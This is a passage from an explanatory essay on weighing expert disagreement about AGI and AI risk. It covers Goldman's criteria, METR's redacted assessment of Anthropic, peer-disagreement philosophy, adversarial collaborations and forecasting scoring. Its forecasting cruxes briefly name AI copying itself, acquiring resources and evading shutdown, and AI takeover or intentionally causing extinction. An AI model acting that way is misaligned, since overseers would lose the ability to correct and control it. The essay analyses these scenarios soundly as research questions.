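The vertical bar means "given". The ratio before the multiplication sign measures the strength of *X*'s opinion alone as evidence, and the ratio after it measures what *Y* adds. If *Y* is as likely to follow *X* when *X* is wrong as when *X* is right, *Y*'s ratio is 1, and the agreement adds no evidence.

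For example, if an expert accepts 80 percent of true claims and 40 percent of false ones, the expert's acceptance of a claim doubles the odds that it is true, raising an even chance to 67 percent. If two such experts reach that opinion independently, the odds quadruple and the probability rises to 80 percent. If there is only one expert, with a thousand followers who believe whatever the expert believes, the probability stays at 67 percent.

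Experts on AI fall somewhere in between. According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton trained many of the scientists at the center of the field, so some of their agreement with him may come from his influence. But a former student who looks hard for flaws in Hinton's argument and finds none still adds some evidence for it, because the student might have found one. Skeptics also share teachers and read one another's work, so their agreement also counts for less than independent agreement would.

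Counts of expert opinion also depend on who is counted. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, about two-thirds of them at universities. Seventy-six percent thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A survey of AI safety researchers might have come out differently, since Field found that people who knew safety research better tended to be more concerned. Signatures are even harder to interpret than survey answers, because a survey records the answers of respondents who disagree, while nobody knows how many people declined to sign the extinction statement.

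The 76 percent were answering a question about a method, not a date, though people often cite them as expert opinion that AGI is far away. A respondent who doubted that method could still have expected a new one to produce AGI within five years. The survey is also old for this field. Its respondents had not seen the systems that produced the mathematical results of autumn 2026, or GPT-6 Astra, which the president of OpenAI said had brought AGI. People cannot yet agree on whether the majority was right, because they disagree about whether Astra is AGI and about whether adding long reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, counts as "scaling up" the approaches of 2025. Anyone who cites the survey now should give its date, because a new survey might find a smaller majority or none.

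#### Credentials

Credentials give no reason to trust one of the three scientists over the others, since they shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for their work on neural networks. The award is excellent evidence that they know how to build AI, but much weaker evidence that they can predict what AI will do to society. Fisher and Severini cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that detailed knowledge of current systems can't establish what AGI will be like, because AGI is still hypothetical.

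Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has an unusually large number of true beliefs about the main questions in a field. In the weak sense, an expert knows the evidence and what other researchers think of it, but could still be wrong about the main questions. Hinton and LeCun are experts in the strong sense about neural networks. But they disagree about whether AGI would be catastrophic, so they can't both be experts in the strong sense on that question, and no one has yet shown which of them is.

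Fisher and Severini therefore want more kinds of people to count as experts on AI's future. An economist may know more than a computer scientist about how quickly firms adopt a technology, and a historian may know more about how earlier technologies changed society. Deferring to technical experts makes more sense on near-term questions, such as how to test a model before its release, because the answers depend more on the technology.

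#### Interests and biases

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. A layperson with nothing else to go on should trust an expert who has no financial interest in the conclusion over one who does.

It is hard to apply this rule to AGI, because interests point several ways:

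- Hinton left Google before signing the extinction statement, so he no longer had an employer to protect. But he has explained the difference between optimists and pessimists as one of mood, and called himself "mildly depressed".
- LeCun worked for Meta, which was building AI, when he argued in Toronto that it was not an existential threat. He later left to start a company that is developing an alternative to language models, which gives him a stake in their limitations. He may also have started it because he already believed in those limitations.
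- Andreessen accuses AI executives of exaggerating the danger to win regulations that would keep out competitors. As an investor in AI, he could lose money if governments restrict it.

Goldman also warns that a whole field can share a bias, for example if its members exaggerate their results to attract funding. Agreement among many experts is then weaker evidence. People who make a living from building AI, investing in it or warning about it have a reason to say that AI is important, while skeptics who sell books and talks have a reason to deny it.

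#### Track records

Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. Ordinary people can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that other people don't. This evidence is stronger when the questions have many possible answers, because a yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck.

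Both sides of the AGI dispute have made predictions that failed. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, but hospitals kept hiring them. In January 2022 LeCun told Lex Fridman that even a vastly more powerful language model would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Within about a year, chatbots could explain this easily. One failed prediction each is not enough to compare the two men's reliability. Forecasting tournaments produce longer records, but mostly on questions about the next few years. Goldman's method works least well for predictions that AI will kill everyone, because nobody would survive to confirm a correct one.

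Goldman's list therefore gives a layperson little basis for choosing between Hinton and LeCun. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) argues that trying to pick the right expert in disputes like this won't reliably lead to a better justified judgment. The list is still useful for exposing weak appeals to authority, such as a count of people who all got their opinion from the same source.

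### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Laypeople usually lack the training to check an expert's claims. Some of the most important evidence about AI is also secret, so outside experts can't check it either. In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about 11 weeks of access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR also interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. These estimates are directly relevant to the dispute between Erdil and Kokotajlo over an intelligence explosion.

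According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help competitors move faster. It had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR was also free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

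The hidden data can change a careful person's conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) explains that someone who looks only at Anthropic's released models could argue that, apart from one jump, progress has not sped up. Including the unreleased models puts the estimated rate of progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which a skeptic like Erdil would want to examine. On this question, a Turing Award winner outside the company has much the same evidence as any other reader.

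Outsiders have to trust someone or suspend judgment. There are good reasons to trust METR:

- It relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.
- It doesn't always accept Anthropic's view. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold.
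- Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it is harder to blame the finding on wishful thinking.

METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Anthropic broadly agrees with the conclusions, but its agreement adds less than a second opinion normally would, because both organizations worked from the same data and could both be wrong if those data were misleading.

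How much people trust METR determines how much they should learn from its report. Suppose two readers each give the acceleration a 20 percent probability before reading the report. One thinks METR would be four times as likely to report the acceleration if it were real than if it weren't, and should move to 50 percent. The other suspects METR would be only 1.25 times as likely, and should move to 24 percent. They can't compare the evidence behind the report to find out whose trust was better placed.

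Readers can reasonably suspend judgment, but legislators may have to act anyway. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the UK House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report in November. The company refused on December 4 in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day under the same title, requesting a confidential copy by December 11. If the company agrees, the committee's own advisers could examine METR's reasoning. The public would still have to trust somebody, but would no longer depend on METR and Anthropic alone.

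### Should informed opponents defer to each other?

Erdil and Kokotajlo both know a great deal about AI, so neither can settle their disagreement by deferring to the other as a layperson might. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally able to judge it. Bondy and Godden explain that peer disagreement occurs when peers have the same evidence and still reach conflicting conclusions. Philosophers disagree about whether this ever strictly happens. METR's report shows that people who work on AI often don't have the same evidence, which is one reason to doubt that it does.

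David Christensen argues for conciliation, the view that peers who disagree should move toward each other's opinions. In his best-known example, from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), friends divide a restaurant bill in their heads. You get $43 each, and a friend who is just as good at arithmetic gets $45. You should both become much less sure of your answers. You can't dismiss your friend's answer just because it isn't $43, since that assumes your calculation was right. You need an independent reason, such as having seen your friend drink a bottle of wine.

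Thomas Kelly objects that conciliation ignores how well each person reasoned. If you added the bill correctly, the figures support your answer, no matter how many friends got a different one. Kelly is right that the figures still count, but that is little help to people who can't tell which of them made the mistake. In the AGI dispute, each side thinks it has read the evidence correctly.

Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends giving a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own, but explains why this rarely applies to disputes that involve many other contested questions. He says that when you disagree with someone, you should ask what chance you would have given yourself of being right in such a disagreement before you worked through the question. With a restaurant bill, you can answer from the record of past bills. Elga contrasts this with Ann and Beth, who disagree about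 abortion and about many related moral and factual questions. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so by Ann's standards Beth is not an equally good judge of the subject, and Ann has no reason to treat her as a peer. If Ann tries to set all the related questions aside, she has too little left to judge Beth by.

Disputes about AGI also involve disagreements on related questions. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well powerful AI would treat people, and the skeptical and concerned forecasters disagreed about how quickly the world changes and how far to trust theory. A concerned person who rates a skeptic's judgment partly by their answers to those questions will find it poor, and the skeptic will think the same of the concerned person's judgment.

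If Ann lacks neutral grounds for calling Beth a peer, she also lacks them for calling Beth a worse judge, so Elga's argument doesn't justify ignoring everyone who disagrees. The same is true of the two sides in the AGI dispute. They don't have to split the difference, but they should be less confident than they would be if nobody as knowledgeable disagreed.

Conciliation is also more complicated when more than two people disagree. If Erdil and Kokotajlo met in the middle, both would put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 35 percent or a little higher. But other well-informed people think it much less likely than Erdil does, and if he gave weight to their views too, his estimate might fall, taking him further from Kokotajlo. How far he should move, and in which direction, depends on how many experts hold each view and how independent they are, which is the problem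 Goldman raised for laypeople.

Neutral grounds are easier to find for narrow questions. Two forecasters who disagree about how to read a test result, or how quickly a company can build a data center, may know how well each has answered similar questions before. If their records are equally good, they should move toward each other's view on that point, even if they don't on AGI as a whole. Take the earlier example of a catastrophe that requires six steps, where a concerned forecaster gives each step 80 percent and a skeptic gives each 32 percent. If they meet halfway on just one step, at 56 percent, the concerned forecaster's total falls from 26 to 18 percent, and the skeptic's rises from 0.11 to 0.19 percent. The concerned estimate goes from 244 times the skeptical one to about 98 times. To converge further, they would need neutral evidence of each other's reliability on the remaining steps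 too.

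## Cruxes and adversarial collaboration

Two people with no neutral way to judge each other's reliability can still look for evidence that would change their minds. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. If someone fears AI mainly because they expect it to resist shutdown, whether AI systems do resist is a crux for that person. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find such a question, then to design and carry out a test or inquiry.

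Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, gave the method its name. They wanted an alternative to the replies and rejoinders that rival researchers publish in journals, and they described it as new. Edwin Locke then told them that he and two opposing researchers, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, had already done something similar, as the journal reported in an *Erratum* (2001). The protocol, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman drafted and the three revised after trying it, goes roughly like this:

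1. Instead of writing a critique, invite the opponent to do joint research. If the differences are large, ask a trusted colleague to act as arbiter.
2. Agree on a first study. Each side names results that would change its mind at least a little, and says in advance how it would interpret results it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down.
3. Accept that the first study will be inconclusive, and let each side propose one more.
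4. Publish together, with separate discussions if the disagreement remains.
5. Leave the data with the arbiter, who can publish even if one side withdraws.

The written predictions matter because people who dislike a result can easily find a reason it doesn't count, and may sincerely remember having thought so all along.

### The Linda problem

Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig disagreed about a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. In earlier experiments by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people judged it more probable that Linda was a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

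Kahneman thought people were judging how closely Linda resembled a stereotype. Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if people estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. When it didn't, he blamed the word "and". Some people might read "bank tellers and active feminists" as covering everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does on a guest list.

They agreed to test a clumsier phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which is hard to read that way. Hertwig predicted that the mistake would vanish, and Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data. Different people estimated each description, and some of them also estimated unrelated "filler" categories, such as high school teachers. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

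| Experiment | Filler categories | Bank tellers | Bank tellers "and are" feminists |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 1 | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| Follow-up that Hertwig proposed | 0 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| Follow-up that Kahneman proposed | 5 | 14.3 | 22.8 |

The mistake appeared in the first study, disappeared in Hertwig's follow-up and returned in Kahneman's. None of the three researchers had expected the new phrase to have the same effect as plain "and" in two experiments and a different effect in the other. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the mistake, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override the stereotype. They still disagreed about how people were reasoning, and wrote separate discussions. Mellers and colleagues considered the project a success anyway, because it had produced a surprising result and new hypotheses to test.

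Later evidence favored Kahneman on the original point. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in a database of replications, a 2021 repeat of the study found the mistake again with Linda, but not with a second fictional character, James. It found no support for Hertwig's explanation.

### Income and happiness

Another of Kahneman's collaborations came much closer to resolution. In 2010 he and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rises with income but levels off between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that happiness keeps rising with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income goes with about the same increase in happiness.

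In *Income and Emotional Well-Being*, Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) reanalyzed Killingsworth's data together. They found that happiness levels off as income rises, but only among the least happy 20 percent of people. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, reports that happiness in that group stops rising at an income of about $100,000, while it rises steadily in the middle range and rises faster above $100,000 in the happiest group.

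Both earlier findings were therefore partly right. The 2010 questions could not distinguish degrees of happiness among people who were already happy, so the leveling off among unhappy people appeared to apply to everyone. Killingsworth's average hid the leveling off among the unhappy minority. This resolved the disagreement in the strict sense for the two men who took part. Deaton did not take part, and Killingsworth and colleagues warn readers not to assume that he endorses the conclusions.

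### Twenty-two forecasters on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on a much harder question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in 2024. A journal version appeared in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

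The organizers chose people who disagreed. The 11 skeptical participants were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in the Institute's 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. The organizers expected them to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 percent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

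Over eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant worked 31 hours. They argued on an online forum, where moderators stepped in when the tone turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarize the other's views and then look for cruxes. Most of the skeptics also attended question sessions with AI risk experts.

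| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptical (%) | Concerned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10 | 25 |
| Median at the end | 0.12 | 20 |
| Mean at the start | 0.54 | 28.4 |
| Mean at the end | 0.46 | 23.8 |
| Range at the end | 0.0001–2 | 2.4–55 |

The skeptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so it is unclear whether they moved toward the other side at all. Five skeptics raised their estimates because of a change of view, and four lowered them. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. At the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was still below the lowest among the concerned participants.

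Most of the change in the concerned group's estimates had little to do with the skeptics' arguments. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six who lowered their estimates cited the response of governments and the public. One of these three went from 60 to 30 percent partly for this reason. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, and a fifth had come to think that AI might take over without causing a catastrophe as the project defined it. The sixth gave no reason.

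Under that definition, a collapse short of extinction counted only if it kept the population below 1 million or yearly world output below $1 trillion for at least a million years. But the gap didn't depend on so strict a definition. When asked whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period, the median skeptic said 1 percent and the median concerned participant said 32 percent.

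### How much is a crux worth?

Participants and organizers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organizers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers then calculated the risk of catastrophe each person should assign if the event didn't happen.

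An alarming event is not a useful crux if it is very unlikely to happen. Skeptics said that two AI-caused disasters of increasing size would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, but they saw only about a 0.25 percent chance of such disasters by 2030. They could therefore expect to learn very little by waiting to see whether the disasters happened. Value of information accounts for this by weighting each possible change of mind by its probability.

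The size of a change is measured on a logarithmic scale. If someone moves from probability *q* to probability *p*, the size is

KL(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

This is the improvement a forecaster should expect from replacing *q* with *p*, if *p* is right and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens. For a crux *C* and a catastrophe *U*, the value of information is then

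VOI = P(*C*) × KL(P(*U* | *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × KL(P(*U* | not *C*), P(*U*))

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent and the chance of the crux at 20 percent. If the crux occurs, the risk falls to 6.2 percent, and if not, it rises to 29.7 percent. These figures are consistent, because 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25. With logarithms to base 10, the change is worth about 0.054 if the crux occurs and 0.0025 if it doesn't, so the value of information is

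0.2 × 0.054 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.013

The most this person could gain, by learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe, is 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5 percent of the maximum. The best question in the project reached at least that percentage for half the concerned participants and at least 9.5 percent for half the skeptics. The skeptics' percentages are higher partly because they were already nearly certain and had less to learn.

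The table shows six of the questions. Each cell gives the concerned group's median first and the skeptical group's second. The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't have to average out as they do in the example.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (%) | Risk if it does (%) | Risk if it doesn't (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25 / 1 | 25 / 1 | 22.8 / 0.10 |
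| Three of five named safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20 / 3 | 6 / 0.10 | 32.4 / 0.10 |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5 percent or more | 30 / 5 | 28 / 1 | 16.7 / 0.02 |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5 / 2 | 40 / 0.20 | 18.9 / 0.12 |
| AI solves one of several famous open problems in mathematics | 10 / 20 | 20 / 0.12 | 23.8 / 0.10 |
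| The US economy grows by at least 4 percent a year | 25 / 10 | 25 / 0.10 | 25 / 0.10 |

Some popular topics turned out to be worthless as cruxes. Finding out whether the US economy would grow rapidly, whether testing of AI models would become mandatory or whether AI would split the parties would not change the median member's estimate of the risk in either group. People can argue about these topics for years without addressing why they disagree about catastrophe.

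### Why the best shared crux closes so little

A question can be informative to one side and still drive the two sides apart. Value of discrimination measures how far two people should expect an answer to bring them together. Their disagreement, *D*, is the size of the change each would make by adopting the other's probability, added together. If their probabilities are *a* and *b*,

*D* = KL(*a*, *b*) + KL(*b*, *a*)

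VOD = *D* now − [P(*C*) × *D* if *C* + P(not *C*) × *D* if not *C*]

Since the two people may also disagree about how likely the crux is, P(*C*) here combines their estimates using the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means they should expect to disagree less once they learn whether the crux is true.

The best shared crux was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The pair in the middle of the ranking was Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both aliases).

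| | Blake (%) | Yael (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15 | 31.5 | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22 | 30.5 | 30.3 |
| Risk after a no | 0.196 | 19.4 | 19.2 |

Their compromise probability of a yes is about 22 percent, and the formula gives an expected fall in disagreement of 5.35 percent. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a gap shrinking from 22.7 to 21.48 points. A plain weighted average of the two later gaps gives 21.7 points, a fall of between 4 and 5 percent, so nearly all the disagreement remains by either calculation.

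The reason is partly mathematical. Anyone who expects their own estimate to rise or fall on average should change it now. Yael's two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely Yael thinks a yes or a no is, average 22.9 percent, which is Yael's starting estimate. The same is true for Blake. So if the two agreed on how likely a yes was, and Yael's estimate stayed above Blake's, the average gap afterward would be the same as the gap today. The gap is expected to shrink only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and so expects Yael's estimate to fall.

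In another pair, by contrast, Flint gave a yes a 1 percent chance and Riley gave it 55 percent, and learning the answer should remove 23 percent of their disagreement. The best cruxes are therefore events that two people would interpret the same way but assign very different probabilities.

Skeptics also can't consistently expect a question to raise their estimate of the risk by much, because their current estimate should already reflect the answers they expect. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently see more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it at 1 percent or higher, since a 10 percent chance of a 1 percent risk already amounts to 0.1 percent.

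Other questions would increase disagreement. For example, if three of the five named safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6 percent. The median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change, and neither would those of seven of the nine skeptics who answered. The researchers probably won't change their minds that much, so the most likely result is that concerned people become slightly more worried and skeptics keep their current estimates. For the middle pair, this question would increase disagreement by about 10 percent.

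### The cruxes in 2026

The deadline for the METR question is December 31, 2030, so it can't resolve no for another four years, although it could resolve yes sooner. METR's reports on Anthropic in autumn 2026 concerned a different question, how much AI speeds up AI research. A yes would require all three abilities, in real-world conditions or a close simulation, by the evaluators' own standards. People might still disagree about what a yes meant. A skeptic with the alias James pointed out that a model might have the abilities "only barely", and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants said they would be less worried after a yes, because it would show that the tests were working.

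The mathematics question has progressed much faster. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the remaining Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. AI solved a Millennium problem in 2026, which appears to meet the condition four years before the deadline. Both groups had thought this improbable, though the skeptics considered it more likely than the concerned participants did.

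By their own forecasts, this should hardly change either group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. Patel, by contrast, came to expect advanced AI sooner because of the progress in mathematics. The two reactions are compatible, since a result can be strong evidence of when powerful AI will arrive and very weak evidence of whether it will be dangerous. The next impressive result may therefore not settle the argument about risk.

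### Did they understand each other?

Critics of the 2022 tournament had suggested that the superforecasters didn't know the arguments for AI risk. The 2023 project makes that explanation much less plausible. In a survey at the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists matched well. Skeptics correctly reported that concerned people think alignment is technically hard and that competition makes developers careless. Concerned participants correctly reported that skeptics doubt long theoretical arguments and think it would be very hard to kill everyone.

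Field's survey suggested that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. That may be true of many machine-learning researchers, but these skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, including reading recommended by the other side's allies, and their median estimate moved by 0.02 percentage points.

Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because people can summarize an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it compelling. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them or got its facts wrong, and the researchers didn't ask every participant directly whether they felt understood.

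### More agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organizers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included human extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe drop in well-being, caused by AI itself or by people misusing it. The table shows each group's median probability that at least one would happen.

| Period | Concerned (%) | Skeptical (%) |
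|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35 | 7.6 |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3 | 12 |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1 | 20 |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40 | 30 |

The totals are close, but the groups expect trouble at very different times. (The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.) The groups also gave similar median probabilities, 88 and 90 percent, that AI would surpass humans at more than 95 percent of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median skeptic in 2450.

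Skeptics gave three reasons for the delay. The last few percent of tasks might be the hardest, as they have been for self-driving cars. Robots might lag behind software, and people might decide not to use powerful AI widely.

This agreement is real but limited, because the groups reach similar totals partly by counting different disasters. The median concerned participant put the chance of AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 at 12 percent, while the median skeptic put it at 0.02 percent. For a severe loss of well-being through misuse, skeptics gave the higher figure, 4 percent compared with the concerned group's 2 percent. The result could still matter for policy. A skeptic who sees a 30 percent chance of serious harm over a thousand years has a reason to support lasting institutions, even without fearing that time is short.

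### Why didn't they converge?

Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to differences in worldview, such as how far to trust theory. They also raise the possibility that motives, as well as reasoning, shape people's beliefs.

Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their estimates. This could reflect loyalty or a reasonable inference: if people whose judgment you trust become alarmed, they have probably learned something that would alarm you too. Rosenberg and colleagues think inference is more likely, but their data can't separate the two. Skeptics also said a finding by METR would raise their estimate tenfold, whatever their fellow skeptics thought of it, which is evidence against loyalty being the whole explanation.

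Selection probably explains part of the result. The skeptics had stayed below 1 percent through a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments, so the group was unlikely to include anyone those arguments could easily persuade. The organizers also left out everyone with a middling view. A random sample of informed people might have moved more, though its members would also have disagreed less to begin with.

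It may also be that 2030 is too close. Participants were forecasting the state of the world in 2100, and many things that will affect it can't happen within seven years. Nobody asked participants how they would react to several cruxes at once, either. Ten independent questions that each removed 5 percent of the remaining disagreement would together remove about 40 percent. But the project's questions aren't independent, since if AI evades shutdown, it is also more likely to write and release its own software.

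The measures may understate or overstate what would change people's minds, because people are poor at predicting this. Concerned participants often said that new policies would barely affect their risk estimates, but several later lowered them because of the political response to GPT-4. After ten minutes on the question about escalating disasters, their median estimate of the risk if the disasters happened was 37 percent. It was 17 percent after they spent an hour on a nearly identical question, with individual answers ranging from 6 to 90 percent. The forecasts and code are public in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository, so other researchers can check how much the rankings depend on answers like these.

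The simplest reading is that discussion gave the participants very little new evidence about the future. They began with different priors, and when they learned the other side's views, they found they had mostly accounted for them already. On this reading, their priors differed because their worldviews did, and nothing that happened in eight weeks could correct those priors because the questions were about the distant future. Motivated reasoning may have contributed, but it isn't needed to explain the results.

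### What made the difference

The income dispute was easier because the answer was already in data that both men accepted, so they needed a better analysis rather than a new event. Their findings could also both be true of different people, so neither had to admit that his work was worthless. In the Linda experiments, testing was quick and cheap, but both theories were flexible enough to accommodate the surprise. The forecasters had neither of the income dispute's advantages. Nobody has data on a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and it will either happen by 2100 or not.

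The forecasters also disagreed about what some evidence would mean. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. The groups were also divided internally. Some participants thought such growth would show that people could control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that very powerful AI existed. Kahneman's protocol would have the parties agree on what the growth would mean before looking at any figures.

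That suggests starting with a smaller dispute about AI, such as whether AI agents can do a particular job unsupervised or how much they speed up a company's research. These disputes are closer to the income question than to a dispute over the fate of humanity. Opponents could agree on the data, write down what each result would mean and have an answer within months. They would still disagree about 2100, but they would have settled one of the intermediate questions.

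AI may also help design tests. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes its use in a dispute among psychologists. Forecasters might use AI to propose cruxes, since the 2023 participants needed eight weeks to consider about 250 ideas and had time to forecast on fewer than 40 questions. A language model could suggest thousands and check for ambiguous wording. But participants would still have to judge for themselves what would change their minds, and some might hesitate to let an AI system choose the test of whether AI is dangerous.

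## Forecasting tournaments and bets

An adversarial collaboration works only if the opponents can agree on a test. A forecasting tournament requires less agreement, because the organizers write the questions and everyone answers the same ones. People who agree on little can then see whose predictions came true. A bet lets two people do the same, and the one who was wrong pays the other.

### How a tournament works

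A good tournament question leaves little room to argue about the answer. The organizers write resolution criteria, which define in advance what counts as the event happening. Strict criteria can exclude events very close to what people had in mind. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50 percent chance by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models.

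Participants answer with probabilities, and a scoring rule turns each probability into a grade once the answer is known. The best-known rule is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

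Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Suppose someone believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The score they should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, and the term before it is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper". Without the squaring, a forecaster who believed the probability was 70 percent would do best by reporting 100 percent.

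Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about very small probabilities applies to the Brier score. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent will score worse than one who says 1 percent by only 0.00008 per question on average. People also find it hard to put such small chances into numbers. In a 2023 survey by the Institute, the median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when respondents answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

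### When the answer is decades away

Questions about the catastrophe people care about may take decades to resolve, and questions that resolve within a year or two often have a debatable connection to it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes two ways to address this problem.

One approach is to ask about a cluster of early warning signs of a distant outcome. Each should be closely related to that outcome but not to the other signs, so that each adds new information. In 2015, for example, experts picked three early signs of a future in which AI severely disrupts office work by about 2040.

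The other is reciprocal scoring, which grades forecasters on how well they predict one another. The organizers randomly divide people with excellent records into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. If one team's median for a catastrophe by 2100 is 2 percent and the other team predicted 3, the organizers can score the prediction the same day. If the teams can't collude and don't guess lazily, each should do best by studying the question and giving its own best estimate, because it expects the other team to do the same.

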